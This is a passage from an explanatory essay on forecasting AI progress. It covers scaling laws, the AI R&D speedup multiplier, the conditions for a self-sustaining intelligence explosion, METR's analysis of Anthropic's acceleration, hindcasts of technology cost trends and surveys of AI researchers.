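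Only computational power is on a ratio scale, and Kurzweil doesn't give the conversion rule that the other three would need. His claim that the change will be so profound that it's difficult to comprehend is more defensible, because it doesn't require a ratio.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted in 2024 that artificial superintelligence would be 10,000 times smarter than a human by 2035. The number could mean several things. If it means speed, the machine would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Someone could test that with a clock, but a fast mind of ordinary ability would reach only the conclusions an ordinary person reaches with more time. If it means quantity, there would be 10,000 human-level systems, about as many workers as a large company employs. If it means solving problems 10,000 times harder, forecasters would first need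 a way to measure how much harder one problem is than another. The nearest available unit is the time a person would need, but many hard problems are ones most people could not solve with any amount of time.

### Why a millionfold more computing is not a millionfold more ability

Kurzweil's conversion would work if ability rose in proportion to computing power, but experiments with language models have found a much weaker relationship. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. When they used computing efficiently, the error fell in proportion to computing raised to the power of −0.05. A millionfold increase therefore multiplied the error by

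(10⁶)^−0.05 = 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5

so a million times more computing cut the error in half. The formula treated all of the error as something that more computing could eventually remove.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) replaced that exponent. It found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and it separated out the part of the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper's fitted constants imply that the removable part shrinks with an exponent of about −0.15, so a millionfold increase in computing cuts it to about an eighth.

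People who expect a lot from more computing can reasonably reply that a small improvement in error can greatly improve what a system can do. An AI that makes a mistake on 5% of the steps in a task, and can't recover from any of them, finishes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. Halving its error rate to 2.5% raises that to 8%, or 13 times as often. The measure of error in the scaling experiments also understates some of the gain, because it is the logarithm of a probability. Reducing that error from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability that a model gives the correct next word from about 2% to about 14%.

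The reply shows that halving the error rate can matter enormously, but it doesn't give a single multiplier for intelligence, because the effect depends on the length of the task. On a 10-step task, the same improvement from 5% to 2.5% error per step raises the success rate only from 60% to 78%. A forecaster could therefore get almost any multiplier by choosing the task length.

More recent evidence shows that computing is only one source of improvement. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. A fixed exponent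 would not capture either change, because developers found better ways to use the computing they had.

A developer can also use extra computing power to run more copies of a model, and a millionfold increase could run a million copies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviewed experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. He found that adding agents gets through a large set of problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that the data are more limited than he would like. OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is a prominent possible counterexample, because many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents. Either way, running a million copies of a model does not make it a million times more able, just as a million average chess players could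 not beat a world champion simply by voting on moves.

### A multiplier that forecasters can define

Forecasters can avoid measuring intelligence by asking how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* calls this the AI R&D progress multiplier. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would make in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. Sarma and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

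The definition covers only better algorithms, which the scenario assumed make up about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. A multiplier of 5 therefore triples the overall rate of progress, because half of it runs five times as fast and the other half at the old speed (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3).

The scenario's supplement on the speed of takeoff gave the forecasters' estimated multiplier for each stage of AI development. These multipliers are demanding because any work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If 80% of a 100-day research project runs 50 times faster and the other 20% runs at its old speed, the project takes 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would still take 20 days, a multiplier of 5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and the last column of the table applies it to each stage.

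| Stage in *AI 2027* | Estimated multiplier | Most of the work that can stay at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% |

At a multiplier of 250, a year-long project would have to finish in about a day and a half. A one-day task that could not be sped up, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, would take up most of that time.

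The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If thinking took almost no time while experiments stayed slow, they would think much harder about which experiments to run and would run fewer of them. The real limit would then be higher than the table implies, by an amount that depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forecasts of multipliers in the hundreds require that substitution to work very well.

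### When does the loop sustain itself?

A high multiplier doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. AI could make research ten times faster, and the pace could then stay at that level. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement has to speed up research enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, calls this "self-sustaining acceleration". They define it as AI systems being enough to accelerate progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They chose a new term because people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the nine wrote that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

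A simple model shows where the threshold lies. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of computers gets out of it. Let E be the research effort and g the growth rate of S. Then

g = kE^λ / S^β

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

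Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays the same. If the software becomes twice as good, the same machines do twice as much research, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The same condition can be stated in terms of research effort. After software quality doubles, researchers need 2^(β/λ) times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate. The better software provides twice as much effort, so growth speeds up if 2^(β/λ) is below 2.

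For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1. If β is 0.5, the next doublings take 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 41 months. This is the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population, and here too the equation must fail before its final date. If β is 1.5, the next doublings take 17 months and then 24. AI does all of the research in both cases, but the doublings get faster only in the first, so a date for full automation can't also be used as a date for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point and notes that some people have treated full automation as sufficient for an explosion.

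*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics. The effects of an improvement compound if it leads to more than one further improvement of the same size in the next generation of AI, and die away if it leads to less than one. The paper adds that a system can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be very fast without the threshold being passed. A forecaster who watches only the pace of progress could therefore be wrong about whether a system has passed it.

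In reality, people still do part of the research and companies keep buying computers. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or about a hundredfold in four years. Rapid progress while computing grew a hundredfold is poor evidence that the loop could keep going without such growth.

### From faster code to faster progress

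Measurements of how much AI helps researchers range from a slowdown to a 52-fold speedup. Much of the spread is due to differences in what was measured, from single pieces of code to a whole company's progress.

The largest reported speedup is also for the narrowest task. Anthropic reported that, in a test it designed and ran itself, one of its models made a program for training a small AI run 52 times faster. With the same speedup in training Anthropic's main models, each computer would do the work of 52, but engineers have already spent years speeding up those training programs, which probably leaves less room for improvement.

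A METR study shows how much the starting point matters. Volunteers compete in a "speedrun" to train a small language model called NanoGPT, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reported that METR gave six AI models the already optimized program from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000, but they contributed only small improvements. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, and most of those hours go into ideas that fail. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 steps and 1,100 hours.

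*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches is very productive in an unpicked orchard and nearly useless in one that people have already picked over, so the number of apples it picks in the unpicked orchard doesn't tell us how high it can reach. The 52-fold result probably came from an algorithm that people had done little to optimize, whereas improvements to leading AI systems have to come from algorithms that people have already optimized extensively.

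#### Programmers

METR's trial of early 2025 is still the best-known experiment on programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in code they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

Newer models seem to speed developers up. The follow-up experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR (2026) now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the hours spent on one task no longer measure their work. The 2025 result is out of date as an estimate of the speedup, but it is still useful evidence that people misjudge their own speedup.

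Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. AI research has similar slow steps, such as testing whether an idea works at full scale, so the gap between activity and releases is a reason to distrust any multiplier based on the amount of code.

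#### A whole company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff copied short snippets out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then moved to agents that write and edit whole files. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the company's best internal model in October reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

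METR has good reasons to give these figures little weight. The October numbers came from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions.

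The gap between the employees' figure of 12 and METR's estimate of about 2 for the whole company probably has less to do with exaggeration than with the share of work that AI speeds up. Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would only reduce 12 to 8. But if AI makes just under half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about 1.7 times faster. The employees could therefore be roughly right about the tasks they do with AI, even if the company is progressing less than twice as fast.

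METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval is narrower than that range because it covers only statistical error in the trend.

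The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure for all developers, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also thought that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks might overstate the real improvement.

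METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and said that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the multipliers in *AI 2027*, because METR measured all progress and the scenario counted only algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as normal to produce an overall pace of 1.7. That is roughly half the multiplier of 5 that *AI 2027* forecast for a superhuman coder.

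| What someone measured | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program | 52 times faster | Anthropic's own test |
| Open-source programming, early 2025 | 19% slower | METR's randomized trial |
| Open-source programming, follow-up | 1.04 to 1.2 times faster | METR's trial, probably too low |
| Coding activity and software releases | Up to 180% more activity, 30% more releases | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
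| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | About 12 times higher | Staff's own estimates |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times faster | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |

The last figure is more independent than a company announcement because METR did the analysis and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, doesn't accept payment for such work. But Anthropic supplied the scores, and outsiders can't check those for unreleased models.

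#### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's published estimates were lower. In September it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, although TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 already put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The later report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added models Anthropic had not released. An estimate that rises this much in about six weeks depends heavily on the last few models, so a disappointing model could lower it again.

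A doubling in the pace of AI research matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a sign of greater danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, and gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private one. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

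The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Someone reading the public version would have read that the company was below the threshold, although its evidence couldn't establish this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

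Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, accepted many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Has the loop started?

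AI is clearly helping to improve AI. The dispute is about whether the feedback is anywhere near strong enough to sustain itself.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If we treat this as a reproduction number of 0.1 to 0.2, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the total is 1.11 to 1.25 times the first one. The feedback would help, but progress would still depend on people and new computers.

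Naam bases his case partly on OpenAI's data about its internal use of AI, in which the systems could automate only short stretches of research. He also argues that returns diminish at every step, so even AI that did all the research would need exponentially more computing and money to keep accelerating. His evidence on parallel agents implies a low λ, which makes the condition for a self-sustaining loop harder to meet. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending. Each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

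METR's report weakens Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of speeding up. Progress had sped up at Anthropic, though the evidence was in models he couldn't see. The report doesn't refute his other arguments, because a doubled pace doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. A company that hands half of its work to much faster machines gets a large one-time increase in speed. To speed up again, it has to hand over more of the work or improve the machines again, and the second increase may be harder than the first.

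METR thinks more acceleration is a serious possibility. It saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, computing or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its current view. Failing to find a bottleneck in 11 weeks is some evidence that there isn't a severe one close by. It is weaker evidence against the slow rise in difficulty that Garicano and Imas describe, which would make each advance take more resources without stopping progress at a particular point.

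The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason to expect the loop to strengthen. As noahpinion summarizes his argument, AI went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, and AI research resembles the mathematics that these systems do well because both reward enormous persistence in trying known techniques on problems that nobody has had time for. The comparison is plausible for work like speeding up code, where a computer can check each attempt in minutes. It is less convincing for ideas that need an expensive training run to test, because each new attempt means paying for another run.

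The two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* don't claim to know whether a long and rapid acceleration will happen. They discuss several reasons it could end early, including limits on data and experiments, and AI skills that help only with AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out such an acceleration. They call the paper's estimates of the strength of each part of the loop "very loose". The most uncertain estimate is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress, and AI companies hold unpublished data that could narrow it down.

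## How far ahead can a technology trend be extrapolated?

Researchers can test the method behind a forecast for 2045 without waiting until 2045. In a hindcast, they pick a date in the past, fit the method only to data from before that date, and compare its forecast with what happened next. They have done this for dozens of technologies, so we have a fair idea of how quickly such forecasts go wrong.

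### Six rival laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws of progress across 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. One of the laws was a general version of Moore's law, in which any technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

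| Law | What the cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total number of units ever produced | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | The same total, one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time alone | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Units produced this year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and the total | Worse at long range |
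| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Large, erratic errors |

They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so a forecast three times too high counts the same as one three times too low. The square root of this error grew linearly, by about 2.5% for each extra year of forecasting. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of about two in either direction after eleven years. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five after twenty-one years.

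Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws. Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When production grows that way, cost falls exponentially with time under Wright's law, just as it does under Moore's law.

The two laws would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly, as it could for AI chips if the steep rise in spending levels off. But few technologies in the database ever had a large fall in production, so these hindcasts are little help in choosing between the laws when production falls sharply. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law was again only slightly better. It also reports that the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between them doesn't confirm a date.

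Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast badly, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The law was flexible enough to fit random variation in the data as well as the trend. A close fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that a curve will forecast well.

### Why errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large the error of a simple extrapolation should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.1, the cost after one year is typically about 10% above or below what the drift alone would give.

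The shocks are permanent in this model, which statisticians call a random walk with drift. If a shortage makes a technology 20% more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that the cost will keep changing at that rate. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute σ²τ after τ years. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes, which gives it a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast, so the resulting error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large. Together:

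variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from having the wrong slope. With 20 years of data, the two terms in the bracket are 5 and 1.25 for a five-year forecast, and 40 and 80 for a forty-year one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many as possible. The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, with a bad year tending to follow a bad year. Let θ be the fraction of one year's new shock that carries over into the next. The formula then becomes

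variance = σ²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

which reduces to the first version when θ is zero. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly every distance. With 20 years of data, it raises the standard error by about 36%.

The correction is less secure than the rest of the formula because its θ value of 0.63 was chosen to fit the errors. Estimates of θ from the individual price records averaged only about 0.25, though most of the records are too short to measure it well.

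### From a wrong price to a wrong date

A forecaster can estimate how many years off a singularity date could be by dividing the error in a price forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the yearly rate of improvement on that scale.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, its natural logarithm grows by 0.52 a year. For illustration, this example sets σ to 0.5 and m to 20. At 20 years the bracket in the simple formula is 40, so the standard error is 0.5 × √40, or 3.2. Dividing by 0.52 converts this to 6.1 years. At 40 years the same calculation gives 10.5 years.

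The table replaces those invented numbers with rates and σ values that Farmer and Lafond estimated from real price records. It keeps m at 20 throughout, and the corrected columns use θ = 0.63.

| Technology | Yearly rate | σ | 20 years ahead, simple | 20 years, corrected | 40 years ahead, simple | 40 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 3.0 years | 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
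| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Illustration | 0.52 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |

These are standard errors, so a 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction. Even for transistors, that means about eight years either way on a 20-year forecast.

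When a technology improves faster, a given error in price corresponds to less time, but its price is also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so for those that improve quickly, the two effects nearly cancel and a faster rate makes the forecast date little more precise.

A target is also more likely to arrive very late than very early. In the illustration, the standard error of the drift is 0.11. If the true drift is 0.11 below the estimate, a target forecast to be 20 years away arrives about five and a half years late, but if it is 0.11 above, the target arrives only three and a half years early.

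By this standard, Kurzweil's hardware forecast was not unusually bad. After 18 years, computing was about six years behind his curve. For an 18-year forecast, the corrected formula gives a standard error of 3.8 years using the values for transistors and 6.7 years using those for memory chips.

His date of 2045 does worse. Extending the actual trend from 2023 puts his billionfold threshold in about 2076, 53 years ahead. The standard error is 9 years using the transistor values and 16 using the memory values, so 2045 is between two and three and a half standard errors too early. However, there is little evidence that the formula works this far ahead.

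### What the error formula leaves out

Only one of the 53 price records, for American milk, is long enough to test a 40-year forecast. The transistor record covers 38 years. The right-hand columns of the table are therefore extrapolations themselves, from a formula whose main test covered forecasts of up to 20 years.

For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted. Moving every date later to correct for this would be risky, because other forecasts have been too pessimistic. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert judgement and trend models on six energy technologies, in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

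Selection probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved. They based that decision on the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period. For several decades, American experts had predicted nuclear costs about three times too low, so people made confident forecasts about technologies that this test excludes. The database has a similar bias, because a product that fails early is unlikely to leave decades of price data.

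The formula also can't correct for a wrong threshold, such as a poor estimate of how much computing a human-level mind needs. Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power span a range that would take 22 years to cross at a 16-month doubling time. If we treat that as an error of 11 years either way and combine it with the four-year error for transistors over 20 years, the combined error is 11.7 years. Halving the trend error would only reduce this to 11.2 years, so better evidence about the threshold would improve the date much more than better price data.

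Bends in the trend are harder to account for. Some of the price records change direction, so the measured errors already include ordinary breaks. But none of these technologies did the research that improved it. If AI begins to do the research that improves AI, the drift will change, and the formula assumes a constant drift.

### How often trends break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years it put a technology ahead of its previous trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

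A study of 38 technology trends found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and ten events caused these jumps. The largest was in explosive power, where nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, while the first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power.

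The average trend that AI Impacts studied had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, which gives a 4% chance of one over 40 years. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this rate should be too high for technology in general. But most of the jumps it found came after 1800, so a long-run average could understate the modern rate.

Lasting changes of pace are more common and probably matter more for dates. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needs checking. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Until the late 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this had risen by about 0.4 degrees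 a year. It then rose from 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero in about two years, from 1986 to 1988, which would have taken more than two centuries at the earlier pace.

Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole way. By then planes were so much faster than ships that the record roughly quadrupled. Someone could have predicted this jump by following the range of aircraft, but not by following the crossing record alone. Automation might work in a similar way, if an AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's job still needs the researcher and the next version does not.

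Grace also found that the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that implied a singularity, with ships of infinite size, in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

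Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. The image recognition trend had only two years of earlier competition results, too few to establish much of a trend.

### Hindcasts of AI progress

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of test on AI, though over months rather than decades. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next group's scores.

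The best method used a model's release date to predict its general ability, expressed as one number summarising its scores on many tests, and then used that number to predict its score on an individual benchmark. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting the benchmark score directly from release date and 12 when predicting it directly from training compute. Release date was therefore about as accurate a predictor as training compute, much as Moore's law was about as accurate as Wright's. However, there were so few leading models that the ranking of the methods could easily change.

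Pimpale and colleagues then forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They predicted 54% for a model in a simple set-up and 87% for one with the best tools and prompts. That 33-point gap is several times the typical error in the hindcasts, so anyone grading the forecast would need to decide which set-up counts before judging the trend.

Forecasts of how many large AI models developers will train have also passed a test on past data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) compares its predictions with the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count falls within the 90% range. The ranges are wide, however. For models trained with more than 10²³ operations by 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

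#### Time horizons

METR's trend is harder to test because it is so short. While preparing its first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted a line to nine models from 2023 and 2024. Using only the 2024 models halved the doubling time, so METR concluded that no extrapolation from those data would be robust and added older models. Farmer and Lafond's formula was built for prices, but the same reasoning applies here. With two years of data, uncertainty about the slope accounts for half of the variance in a forecast two years ahead.

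A longer data series hasn't shown which curve the trend follows. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fits four reasonable models to METR's newer data. They match the past data about equally well but produce very different forecasts. METR's original exponential fit had an R² of 0.98, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) objects that METR compared it quantitatively with only two alternatives. Even a thorough comparison of fits would not replace a hindcast, as the failure of Nordhaus's law showed.

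*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours early in 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in April. The old trend would not have reached 16 hours until about late October, so the extrapolation was roughly half a year too slow after only a few months. METR's estimate for Mythos is uncertain enough that the real gap could be zero or much larger.

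*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, includes a longer forecast. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to extend the trend three years, to October 2028, and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At the paper's doubling time of about five months, the time horizon would take about a year and a half to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. The paper calls the forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

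#### A changing ruler

A hindcast works only if the unit stays the same. A kilowatt-hour means the same now as it did in 1980, but AI researchers replace their tests as models become too capable for them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its larger 2026 set. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio is right, changing the tasks would by itself shorten a seven-month doubling time to less than six months. Seven models are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

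Costa also checked whether there was enough public data for a forecast based on training compute. Of 62 selected AI systems, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. METR had not measured any of the 35 systems that anyone can download and run, and most of the other 27 had no compute estimate. Nearly three quarters of the quantitative results in the audit came from METR's programme, so an error in its methods would affect most of the evidence.

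The long tasks that matter most for today's forecasts are the least well measured. When METR introduced the larger set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the measured trend will bend as models reach those tasks, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

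## What do surveys and forecasting crowds add, and how are they scored?

METR's tasks and Kurzweil's price charts cover only what somebody has measured. Surveys and forecasting websites add the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people on questions such as whether AI will meet an obstacle that no chart contains. Their most recent estimates for when something like human-level AI will arrive range from 2028 to 2098.

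### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey called this "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those, AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

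Other respondents, picked at random, answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The last two columns of the table give the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | People in the sample | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
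| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The 2042 estimate was already 21 months old when AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026. AI Impacts' researchers also think the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite.

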